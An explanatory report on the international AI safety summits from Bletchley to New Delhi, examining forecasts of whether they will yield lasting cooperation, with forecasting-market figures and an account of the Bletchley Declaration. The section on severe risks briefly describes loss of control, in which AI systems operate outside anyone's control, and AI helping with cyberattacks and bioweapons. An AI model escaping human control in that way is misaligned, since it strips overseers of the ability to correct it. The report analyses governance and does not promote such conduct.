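# Forecasts of lasting international cooperation on AI safety and the record of the AI summits, 2023 to 2026

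## The summits and what lasting cooperation would mean

The AI summits are meetings where governments discuss the most capable artificial intelligence and how to address its dangers. The United Kingdom held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva in June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo. Company executives and researchers also attend, but the main text of each summit is a statement by governments and a few intergovernmental bodies, such as the European Union.

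No government is obliged to return to the summits or to do what it agreed to at the last one. So it is uncertain whether the series can grow into lasting cooperation on safety, and observers have disagreed about it since 2023.

### Frontier AI and severe risks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a contract, writing software and answering questions about chemistry. Governments at the first summit used this definition in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based forum of companies, universities and public bodies, also defines frontier AI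 by capability and sets no threshold of size or computing power. It includes AI agents as well, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human intervention. A model that counted as frontier in 2023 no longer does, but cheaper and more widely available systems now have its abilities.

Few organisations can build such models. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley Park.

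Severe risks are the large-scale harms that frontier AI could cause or help people cause. Three recur in the summit literature. The first is that AI can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same skill, and it is not yet clear whether they or attackers gain more. The second is that AI can give expert-level laboratory instructions to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices do this. The third is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

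The evidence for these worries is uneven. Criminals and state-associated groups already use AI in cyberattacks. The evidence that people could lose control of AI comes more from laboratory studies, modelling and theory, and in November 2026 the World Internet Conference still judged that nobody understands well enough what could trigger the most catastrophic outcomes. Governments therefore have to decide how much to prepare for harms, some of which are still conjectural.

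### Why one country cannot manage them alone

A government can regulate companies on its own soil but not developers abroad, even though its hospitals, banks and power stations are exposed to whatever those developers release. Leaders at the second summit acknowledged in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (published by the UK government, 2024) that AI's benefits and risks will affect all states.

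Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model for anyone to download. As Bengio and colleagues explain, nobody can recall such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is monitoring. When a company publishes a model under one country's law, no other country can reverse that decision.

Competition also makes cooperation harder. The pace of development pushes companies to put speed ahead of risk management, and a similar pressure plausibly works between states. A government that slows its own developers while its rivals carry on gives up an advantage and is still exposed to the rivals' models. It will be more willing to act if it has reason to think others are acting too.

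Governments also need information from each other. When a fault or method of attack appears in one country, the others are warned only if someone tells them. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The sample can't support a worldwide estimate, but cooperation would have to start with arrangements like these.

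Some AI risks don't need a summit. National authorities can test models, protect infrastructure and write liability law by themselves, and governments at Bletchley claimed only that "many" of the risks were international. Because there are few frontier developers, an agreement among a handful of countries could cover most of them, but it would miss a large share if any one of those countries stayed out.

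### How a summit works

Summit hosts are chosen ad hoc, according to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025). The host then decides whom to invite and sets the agenda. The Washington think tank CSIS wrote in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* that the British government had "considerable license" to fit the first agenda to its own national aims, and expected the next hosts to have the same chance. For the 2027 Geneva summit, the Swiss government has likewise chosen the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities, prosperity for all and trustworthy use (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

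Officials negotiate the text in the months before the meeting. The senior officials, called "sherpas", are the personal representatives of heads of state or government. Most of this work is not public, but the European Union published records of its part in the Paris text. According to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Commission gave notice in November 2024 that it meant to take part, and on 2 December the member states authorised it to negotiate. National delegates discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January and sent in written comments. The Commission submitted the final version on 4 February. According to the Council's *End of written procedure* (2025), every member state had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

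The wording of a summit declaration is usually settled by the time leaders arrive, but the list of countries endorsing it is still open. Eight days before the New Delhi summit, the Council sent EU delegates a revised draft, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The draft left the number of participating countries blank and used the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsing countries' names.

Endorsement creates no legal duty. The EU classed the Paris statement as a "non-binding instrument", so no parliament has to ratify it and no court can enforce it. The texts are also worded cautiously. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, which leaves each government to decide what is appropriate. The New Delhi draft contained the word "voluntary" ten times. A government can also endorse a text without joining the projects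 in it. Italy voted for the Paris statement but reserved its decision on joining the AI platform that the statement announced, because it had seen too few details.

Non-binding statements have advantages. The EU went from notice to approval in eleven weeks, whereas a treaty usually takes years. Governments that would refuse a binding rule may accept a shared description of the problem, and CSIS saw value in China's endorsement of the Bletchley text because it gave rivals a common language for discussing shared interests. The summits also avoid military AI, one of the most contentious subjects. A note at the head of the Paris statement, which Digital Watch reproduced in *AI Action Summit* (2025), limits the statement to civil uses of AI and describes this as the earlier summits' approach too.

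The table's dates for the first three summits come from *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies. The New Delhi dates come from *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Adoption of New Delhi Declaration* by NeGD, an Indian government body. However, Nolan (2026), in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, counts five days for the wider gathering there.

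| Date | Place and host | Official name | Main text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul, Republic of Korea (with the United Kingdom) | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris, France | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
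| 18–19 February 2026 | New Delhi, India | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |

### Declarations, commitments, treaties and regimes

All four main texts, whatever their titles, are declarations, meaning non-binding texts that governments endorse at a summit. A declaration mostly records what its signatories believe and intend.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government to do something specific, with no law or penalty behind it. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at Seoul, are an example. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders "note" these commitments but do not make the promises themselves. A commitment is no more enforceable than a declaration, but it is often easier to check because someone has said what they will do and sometimes by when.

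A treaty binds the states that ratify it. None of the summits' main texts is a treaty. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is a treaty, but it did not come out of the summits. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Schneider recalls leading the negotiations on it among 55 countries.

A regime is something broader, a lasting set of rules, routines and bodies through which governments manage a shared problem. One example is the protection of the ozone layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it. They report their production and trade figures every year, scientific panels regularly reassess the evidence, a fund helps poorer countries switch to substitutes, and the parties meet annually and have tightened the timetable several times. Velasco and colleagues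 credit part of the protocol's success to its clearly defined scope. Scope is harder to define for frontier AI, because there is no list of substances to ban and the object of concern changes with every generation of models.

A regime can also work without a treaty. The G7, a club of rich democracies, has no treaty, but its members host in a known order. In the larger G20, the previous, current and next hosts work together so that business carries over. The AI summits have less of this routine. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) updated a memo of the same name from eighteen months earlier. It found that hosts were lined up through 2028, but that structures were informal, agendas still depended on the host, and the secretariat was improvised.

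The order of events is also unusual. Governments normally found an organisation first, and its secretariat then convenes the meetings, as with the annual UN climate conferences. Here the summits came first, and any institution would have to grow out of them. In their 2025 memo, Velasco and colleagues thought this route was flexible and easy at first, but would require harder negotiations later if governments wanted something permanent. They also held that sustained political will matters more than any particular design. That seems right, but political will is difficult to observe directly, so a judgement about durability has to rest on indirect evidence.

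### Four tests of durability

Four questions, asked of each summit, turn "lasting" into something that evidence can settle.

One test of lasting cooperation is whether the leading AI powers stayed involved. These are the countries whose companies build frontier models, above all the United States and China. Without them, a summit text can have many signatures but little effect on the models that cause the concern. Involvement varies by degree, since a government may send its leader or a junior official, and may attend but decline to endorse the text. Attendance and endorsement therefore both count.

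Another test is whether severe risks stayed on the agenda. The G7, the G20, the UN and other forums deal with AI in general. Velasco and colleagues thought the summit series was particularly valuable because it focused on the most capable systems, which no other forum had made its main subject. A summit meets this test if governments name severe risks and do some work on them; a passing reference to "trustworthy" AI is not enough. The agenda can be broad as long as severe risks keep a place on it. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, argued in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues that for India and the Global South, safety is closely tied to inclusion and to the readiness of institutions.

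Another question is whether anyone followed up on earlier promises. Summit promises are not binding, so only conduct afterwards can show whether they meant anything. Some are easy to check. The companies at Seoul undertook to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit, and the ITU cites a civil society tracker that recorded whether each company had done so. A resolution to "intensify and sustain" cooperation is harder to check because it has no date or measure, and almost any later meeting could count as fulfilling it.

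The last test is whether standing bodies remain. A summit lasts only days, but testing models, assembling evidence and keeping records take staff and budgets all year round. A body that has both can continue the work through a change of government or an uninterested host. The main examples are the AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test and study advanced AI, and the team behind the International AI Safety Report. The test is based on what a body does rather than what it is called, since its name and its work can each change without the other.

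A summit can pass one of these tests and fail another. A host might attract every major power by choosing a subject none of them objects to, and leave out severe risks as a result. A host that insists on severe risks might get a strong text but lose the attendance of a major power. Companies might keep their promises because a domestic law now requires it, even though the governments that welcomed those promises have turned to other issues. Technical bodies might keep sharing test results for years after leaders have stopped paying attention, or lose their funding a month after a successful summit. A regime would require mostly favourable answers on all four tests, sustained from one host to the next.

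## What people expected in 2023 and 2024

Few of the people who commented on the summits in 2023 and 2024 said how likely they thought a lasting regime was. Politicians described what they hoped for, campaigners proposed institutions for governments to create, and critics complained about the summits they had just watched. Most of the probabilities come from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where volunteers forecast events. Keeping these kinds of statement separate helps because a proposal that governments ignore is not a failed prediction, and a politician whose hope comes true may have had no particular reason to expect it.

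### Hopes for a global agency and a scientific panel

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments. It then sent the British government a plan for the Bletchley summit. *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (Brakel, 2023) included a draft declaration in which governments would agree to meet every six months, spend more on safety research and appoint a working group to design a global agency for advanced AI. The agency would identify risks, promote agreement on standards, such as limits on dangerous capabilities, and help with enforcement. Brakel wanted the design ready for a second summit, ideally in May 2024. Each government would also require independent audits of potentially dangerous systems before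 release, monitor large concentrations of computing power and restrict open-source release of the most capable models.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, signed the covering letter. They hoped the summit could "kickstart the development of a new international architecture for AI regulation". They also wrote that the world was still locked in an accelerating race and that no company had developed the shared safety protocols they thought necessary. They did not predict that governments would accept the plan. The plan is useful for later comparison because it gives dates and names specific institutions, which most of the hopeful statements from this period do not.

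The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wanted something looser. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (26 October 2023), he described the "ultimate goal" as a more international approach in which countries work together to make sure AI systems are safe before release. But he said Britain would not "rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. For the following week, he proposed a joint statement on the risks and a global expert panel to report on the science. He modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body through which scientists assess climate research for governments.

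Sunak (2023) was more confident after the summit, saying in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that its achievements would "tip the balance in favour of humanity". He called Bletchley the first of a series of international safety summits, and he expected Britain's new AI Safety Institute to be ready to assess the next generation of models before companies deployed them in 2024. A host has reason to praise his own summit, so the speech is weak evidence of what he privately expected. The promise about testing is still useful because it has a date and can be checked.

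Several people took up the idea of a permanent scientific or political body, but they had different bodies in mind. Sunak had proposed a panel of experts nominated by governments. South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, used a speech on the first day at Bletchley to call for an international AI organisation under the United Nations, as CSIS recorded. By August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a Washington think tank, was asking who should take over the scientific report that the British had started. It wanted a report on the risks of advanced AI that would be faster and more technical than the UN's own work and would include more countries than the British effort did. It named three possible homes, all with drawbacks:

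- the network of AI safety institutes, the logical successor, but with an uncertain institutional future;
- the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, which had done similar work well but was somewhat exclusive;
- the International Science Council, which carried less geopolitical baggage.

Carnegie thought the UN could also host the report, but worried that having it produce both this report and a broader UN one would make the work slower, less focused and less independent. The proposal was about design, not about whether governments would pay for a permanent body.

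The writer Calum Chace made a bolder claim in *The Bletchley Park summit on AI safety deserves two and a half cheers*, arguing that political leaders had now spoken publicly about existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival) and that "there is no going back". Chace conceded that the declaration did not contain the word "existential". If Chace was right, later hosts would find it hard to drop the subject, so the claim is still easy to test.

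### A process, not a regime

Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, took a middle position a few days before the Bletchley summit. In *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), it forecast that the summit would not produce a new international regulatory framework. It said the summit could still succeed if it gave governments a shared understanding of the major risks, offered ways to fill gaps in their knowledge, and started a process in which countries without much AI capacity had a real voice.

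The reasons for this caution were mostly general. AI was developing faster than experts had expected. The United States and China were competing over it, and private companies, not governments, were building most of it. International institutions were already struggling with older problems such as conflict and climate change. Any of these would make a quick agreement unlikely, and none would be resolved by the second or third summit.

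Chatham House also reviewed the models being proposed at the time. One was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors access to nuclear materials. Some critics thought this model would work badly for AI, whose inputs are much less specialised than the materials for nuclear power. Another was the International Civil Aviation Organization, which checks the rules that states enforce at home and certifies those that meet international standards. For AI, a small group of countries could adopt minimum standards and restrict AI trade with countries outside the group. This would give outsiders a reason to join, which a declaration does not. A weaker model was a UN working group on cybersecurity, whose regular meetings had pushed governments to learn about the subject and take public positions on responsible behaviour.

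Chatham House thought Britain's safety institute might eventually lead to an IPCC-like body. It noted that critics found the IPCC slow and that its findings are not binding. It judged success by momentum, and said it would be a good sign if a similar AI power agreed to host the next summit, or if a host worked in partnership with countries that lacked their own AI capacity. A series of summits could meet this modest standard for years while doing very little about severe risks.

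Others who attended or watched the summit also gave it conditional approval. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI at Cambridge, saw a risk of a "flashy spectacle for a government on the wane", but hoped the summit had laid a foundation. He thought this depended on keeping up the momentum of the previous few weeks. Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in AI governance, had worked with colleagues on the idea of an International AI Organisation, and Brakel had cited that work. Trager said in the University of Oxford's *Leading AI nations convene for day one of the UK AI Summit* (2023) that the declaration was "short on details" about cooperation.

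In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz called the event symbolic so far. Véliz said its success depended on an adequate and binding international agreement, a standard that a long series of friendly meetings would not meet.

The journalist Isabel Hardman focused on the deal under which governments would test models before release. The deal was voluntary and unenforceable, and the government already had poor relations with technology companies on other matters. Hardman expected it would take "a lot more summits" to find out whether the deal meant anything.

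The commercial briefing *UK AI Summit will promote some global cooperation* (19 December 2023) was more optimistic about the near term. It credited the Bletchley summit with bringing together the American and Chinese governments, which had until then tried to shape global AI principles separately. It also forecast that the scientific report due in 2024 would be influential. That forecast is more meaningful than the one in the title, because a prediction of "some" cooperation is unlikely to be wrong.

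### The sceptics

The most basic doubt before the Bletchley summit was whether anything would come of it. Gulf Today's *Rishi Sunak killer robots summit was a success* (2023) recalled widespread predictions that nobody would come and that any who did would agree on nothing useful. The Spectator's *Sunak’s Bletchley Park gamble pays off* (2023) described similar sneering about attendance and protests over the invitation to China. In his closing speech, Sunak answered people who had said that Britain could never reach an agreement with China.

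All three were defending the summit, and they may have made their opponents' view sound simpler than it was. A more careful sceptic could have expected China to endorse a general, non-binding text and still doubted that China or the United States would accept limits on its own developers. China's signature at Bletchley disproved the simpler view but was consistent with this doubt.

After the summit, critics commonly complained that it had been empty. A commentator in UKTN's *The AI Safety Summit was hollow and overshadowed by celebrity* (2023) dismissed it as "all hollow words and no action" and the worst possible outcome for both British technology and safe AI. ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* added a political reason for doubt, quoting China's vice minister of technology, Wu Zhaohui, who called for more representation of developing countries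 and for AI to be publicly available on open-source terms. Brakel, by contrast, had asked governments to restrict open-source release of the most powerful models. Two sides can both call for global cooperation on AI and still want opposite rules, and the ITPro piece was right to treat this as a problem that a joint declaration does not resolve.

Some of the scorn for the summit had little to do with AI. Ciaran Martin wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that almost any announcement by British ministers at the time attracted "a torrent of cynicism". Martin himself thought the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety. Predictions of failure that rested mainly on the weakness of Sunak's government deserve less weight, because South Korea and France were going to host the next summits.

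Other critics objected to the summit's subject because they thought attention to hypothetical catastrophes would crowd out harms that AI was already causing. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill reported criticism of a narrow guest list and a "doom-laden focus", but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead. DW's *Doomers and tech bosses at odds at Bletchley Park summit* reported that participants disagreed beforehand about whether to put immediate risks first. Helen Margetts wrote in *Professor Helen Margetts shares her insights on the AI Safety Summit* that the narrow focus on existential risk had initially lowered her expectations.

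Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, raised a version of this objection with the government leaders and company executives in the room. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) warned that they risked "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors". These companies had accumulated data, computing power, talent and capital through a business model that had already caused serious privacy and safety harms. If Kak was right, asking them to help design safety arrangements could strengthen the firms that most needed oversight.

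The camp that emphasised severe risks and the camp that emphasised present harms were closer than the headlines suggested. Brakel had recommended that the summit discuss the Australian Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, as examples of simple algorithms that had already disrupted societies. The objection about present harms is mostly a judgement about priorities, not a forecast, but it matters for whether cooperation would last. If many participants doubted from the beginning that severe risks should come first, a later host could move those risks down the agenda without much resistance.

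### Worries about Paris

By the middle of 2024, people knew that France would host the next summit and could base their forecasts on its record. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued in July that the French vision of openness and innovation was at least partly a response to the American and British habit of treating frontier AI as a security problem. France had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but it had also nearly caused the EU's AI Act to fail by trying to weaken the new restrictions on powerful AI systems. It had a commercial interest in light rules because, as CSIS had pointed out after Bletchley, it was one of the few countries with a potentially world-leading AI company.

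Whitfield, in *The AI Safety Summit process*, was gloomier. He described the Seoul summit as a muted follow-up to Bletchley and saw a real risk that France would put national economic growth ahead of safety at its own summit. He warned that this "could unravel the progress made to date". But neglect at one summit would not necessarily undo earlier progress, because safety institutes and company promises could outlast an uninterested host.

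The play-money market *Will the AI Safety summit in France of 2025 weaken AI Safety commitments* on Manifold stood at 56% shortly before the summit, apparently with ten traders and 183 units of play money. The market's creator gave reasons close to Whitfield's. France had appointed AI advisers, including the researchers Yann LeCun and Luc Julia, whom the creator considered hostile to regulation aimed at existential risk, and it had an incentive to join the race for advanced AI. On the other side, the EU seemed more open to regulation, and a lot could change before the summit.

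The market would resolve Yes if governments cancelled or denied at least as many earlier commitments and proposals as there were new safety commitments. If there were no new commitments, it would still resolve Yes unless the most-read mainstream article about the summit covered work on existential risk in a positive or neutral way. One trader objected that counting commitments was a poor measure of safety, and the creator replied that the aim was only to capture the general direction. The market stood at 56% with ten traders, and a single news article could decide the outcome, so it was barely more informative than no forecast.

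### Guest's "risk awareness moment"

In early 2023, months before the Bletchley summit, Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, described in general terms when governments would accept serious limits on AI.

Guest (2023), in *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, defined a risk awareness moment as a point after which concern about extreme risks is so high among the relevant people that extreme measures become "possible, though not inevitable". Extreme risks are those that could cause a global catastrophe or worse. Extreme measures impose a large and obvious burden, such as costs of hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and can include national regulation and agreements between countries. The relevant people vary with the measure. An agreement between AI companies might require convincing only the companies' leaders, while government measures require convincing officials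 in the right parts of the state and perhaps the public.

The argument about international agreements is that a treaty to stop countries from training certain models would require each of them to give up economic and military advantages. Governments do not make that sacrifice while most of their policy elites, meaning senior officials and their advisers, regard the danger as remote. A serious safety agreement therefore has to wait until those elites become alarmed.

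Guest did not specify what would alarm them. It could be an AI system failing badly in public, a book or a film, and opinion could shift gradually or all at once. The idea is therefore broader than a "warning shot", which suggests a single frightening event. Guest thought several audiences had moved closer to being alarmed in the previous six months, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The moment might also never come. AI could improve so quickly that the public has no time to change its mind. And if alarm does come, Guest gave three reasons why it might not be enough:

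- Governments may find the necessary measures too difficult to put in place, especially quickly. An AI system powerful enough to frighten officials might not be far from one that could cause a catastrophe, which would leave them little time.
- People who come to understand how dangerous advanced AI is may also come to understand how useful it could be, and decide that the gamble is worth it.
- Countries may fail to strike a bargain that would benefit them all. The United States and China might each want limits on training but be too afraid that the other would cheat.

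By this argument, governments will not agree to anything that requires them to give up much unless such a moment comes. They could still hold summits and support declarations, scientific reports and voluntary promises, which require little sacrifice and only mild concern. If Guest is right, frequent meetings would be very weak evidence that a binding agreement was getting closer.

This argument is hard to test because a supporter can take any demanding agreement as proof that elites were alarmed, and can explain alarm without an agreement by saying that alarm was never sufficient. Testing it requires a separate measure of official concern, drawn from speeches, budgets or surveys. A demanding agreement between governments that showed no unusual concern would then count against the argument. This could happen, since a government might accept limits on AI mainly to hold back a rival. Guest described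 the piece as a quickly written blog post without the usual checks of a research report, so it is better to treat it as a useful hypothesis than as an established finding.

### What the forecasting sites show

Metaculus combines the probabilities that its users enter. Its most direct question about the first summit was *Will top institutions participating in the UK’s global AI Safety Summit*, which was about whether those institutions would make a concrete and meaningful commitment on safety. It drew 43 forecasters and resolved No. Participants at Bletchley may still have made promises that did not meet that standard.

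A follow-up question, opened on 11 December 2023, had an outcome that was easier to count. *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies* (RyanBeck, 2023) asked how many of the developers that had published policies before the summit would say before 2025 that they intended to follow the G7's code of conduct for AI developers. The answer was Yes for one developer and No for four and for five. Fifteen people made forecasts.

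Accrue, a site that tracks prediction markets, lists a resolved Manifold market on whether the Bletchley summit would lead to an international institution for AI governance. It had 25 traders and a last price of 6%. Another market, on whether China would decline its invitation, had 37 traders and a last price of 2%. Last prices can reflect an answer that has already become obvious, so they are weak evidence of what traders thought in the months before the summit.

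The longest record concerns a treaty between the United States and China, which Metaculus users have forecast in two versions. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), which opened on 12 March 2024, covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* concerns whether both countries will have signed such a treaty. A country that signs a treaty but never ratifies it does not become a party, so signature should be the more likely event. Both versions are broad enough to include a treaty that only monitored AI development without limiting it.

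The 2024 figures below date from before the first deadline passed. The 2025 figures come from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* page, which lists both versions of the question. The 2026 figures are for a question that Metaculus lists as "US-China AI Treaty", which appears to be the version about signature.

| Version and deadline | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have signed, before 2025 | 1% | No | No |
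| Both have signed, before 2030 | 35% | 26% | 12% |
| Both have signed, before 2035 | 58% | 40% | 36% |
| Both have signed, before 2040 | 70% | 50% | 45% |
| Both are party, 2025 | 1% | No | – |
| Both are party, 2030 | 20% | 16% | – |
| Both are party, 2035 | 30% | 25% | – |

The forecasters were right about 2025, but that outcome was easy to predict. Their estimates for 2030 fell from about one in three to about one in eight on the signature question, and fell less on the party question. Very few people made these forecasts. The signature question had 19 forecasters on Metaculus in 2024, 26 in 2025 and 31 in 2026, and the party question had 22 in 2025. Adding a dozen newcomers to a group of 19 can change the result a lot, even if none of the original members changes their mind.

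Larger groups of forecasters gave lower probabilities on stricter questions. On Metaculus in 2026, a group of 110 forecasters put the chance of a US–China treaty limiting artificial general intelligence before 2030 at 5%, and a group of 144 put the chance of the two countries agreeing to limit frontier AI development before 2029 at 9%. These forecasts are about limits rather than monitoring, so they are not directly comparable with those in the table. They suggest that few forecasters expected the two countries to jointly restrain their AI development this decade.

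Forecasters thought a new international agency was much more likely than a US–China treaty. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency, like IAEA* (2023) opened on 8 October 2023, three weeks before Bletchley, and concerns an agency to oversee transformative AI, meaning AI that could change society on a very large scale. The forecast for such an agency before 2030 stood at 50% with 69 forecasters, and by 2026 it had fallen to 42% with 86. These figures are hard to reconcile with a 12% chance of a US–China treaty by the same date. An agency could exist without the two countries, but it would have little of the most advanced AI to oversee. Some forecasters may have had a much weaker body in mind than the IAEA.

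A later Metaculus question, *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, set a lower bar, requiring only that such an organization be established with three G7 countries taking part. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025) recorded a forecast of 46.4% in September 2025. The forecast was 40% that October, then 35% with 86 forecasters and 49% with 90. That 14-point rise, with only four more forecasters, is a reason not to read much into any single figure. Metaculus listed American opposition to safety agreements as a factor that lowered the chance, and an AI disaster that forced countries to cooperate as one that raised it. The second factor is close to Guest's argument.

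An organisation of France, Germany and Italy would meet this question's criteria. It could have staff and a budget but include neither the United States nor China.

### Claims that later events can settle

These are the claims specific enough to score. Brakel's entry is a proposal, so it can be scored only on whether governments adopted it.

- Sunak: Bletchley will be the first in a series of safety summits, and Britain's institute will be able to assess the next generation of models before companies deploy them in 2024.
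- *UK AI Summit will promote some global cooperation*: the scientific report due in 2024 will be influential.
- Brakel: governments should meet every six months and design a global agency for advanced AI.
- Chatham House: the first summit will not create a regulatory framework, but it can start a process that other hosts continue.
- Chace: political leaders will not go back to ignoring existential risk.
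- The commentator in UKTN: the summit's words will not lead to action.
- The critics whom Sunak answered: rivalry will prevent any agreement with China.
- Whitfield: France may put economic growth ahead of safety, which could undo earlier progress.
- Guest: governments will not accept a costly safety agreement unless their policy elites first become alarmed.
- Metaculus forecasters: a US–China AI treaty before 2030 is unlikely, and a new safety organisation with three G7 members before 2029 is about as likely as not.

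## Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government kept the first summit small. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the event, said beforehand that Bletchley Park had little space and that the organisers wanted a tight focus, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). In the end about 150 people came, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023).

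The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists as guests 27 foreign governments, seven multilateral organisations, about 40 companies and industry groups, and slightly more universities, research institutes and campaign groups. The United States sent Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. China sent Wu Zhaohui, and the list also includes Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

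### The declaration

The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on the first day, 1 November. New Zealand was on the guest list but joined only in October 2024, according to a note the UK government later added to the text.

The governments began with AI already used in housing, employment, health care and the courts, and listed bias, privacy and fairness among the problems to address. They then turned to frontier AI, which they said could cause serious harm if people deliberately misused it or if developers failed to keep its behaviour in line with human intent. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems could amplify disinformation. Their strongest warning was of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were concerned partly because nobody fully understood what these models could do,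 which made their capabilities hard to predict.

The Bletchley Declaration's commitments are much weaker than its description of the danger. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies in response, accepting that national approaches might differ. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. They said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety but only encouraged them to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024.

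A week later Clifford told MPs that he thought the declaration was an achievement (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). His reasons were that governments had disagreed even about what frontier AI was, and that in the summer the organisers would have settled for getting AI safety onto the international agenda.

The declaration contains no level of capability at which a developer must stop, no duty to test, no inspectors and no budget. Some participants wanted more. In its summary as chair, the UK government listed ideas that participants agreed to take up again at later summits:

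- turning companies' voluntary commitments into law;
- presuming in some circumstances that a model is dangerous until someone has shown it to be safe, so that it would have to pass "gates" before release;
- letting governments test models during training as well as just before and after release;
- setting standards for how often a model may fail or surprise its users;
- requiring an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure.

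This was the host's account, and other governments did not negotiate it. It rarely indicates how many people supported a proposal, so the list is evidence that participants raised these ideas, not that they were close to agreeing on them.

Clifford told MPs that three questions had been especially hard. One was whether developers should publish their most capable models for anyone to use. Supporters said this made powerful systems transparent and kept them out of the sole control of a few American companies, while opponents said it could not be undone. Participants also disagreed about whether bias and unequal economic effects counted as safety problems. The last question was what countries that use AI but do not build it should get from the arrangement, since almost all the leading developers were in the United States, London or China.

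### A scientific report and two more summits

On the second day the countries represented, again including China, agreed to support a report on the state of the science of frontier AI. Britain commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it and promised a secretariat. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) specified that the report would summarise existing research, make no policy recommendations and appear before the next summit.

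An MP asked Clifford whether a text that 28 countries had to agree on would be out of date as soon as it appeared. Clifford replied that this worry was the reason for holding the next summit after six months instead of twelve. South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France would host the next meeting in person a year after Bletchley, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023).

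The new hosts would set their own agendas, but Clifford said Britain had pitched the meetings as AI safety summits and both countries had accepted on that basis. A spokesperson for the French presidency welcomed the work on risks that "certain Frontier AI models could cause", which suggested continuity at the time. Clifford was leaving government two days after the hearing, and Emran Mian, the senior official who appeared with him, said the department had not decided who would lead the work on future summits.

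### The dispute over present harms

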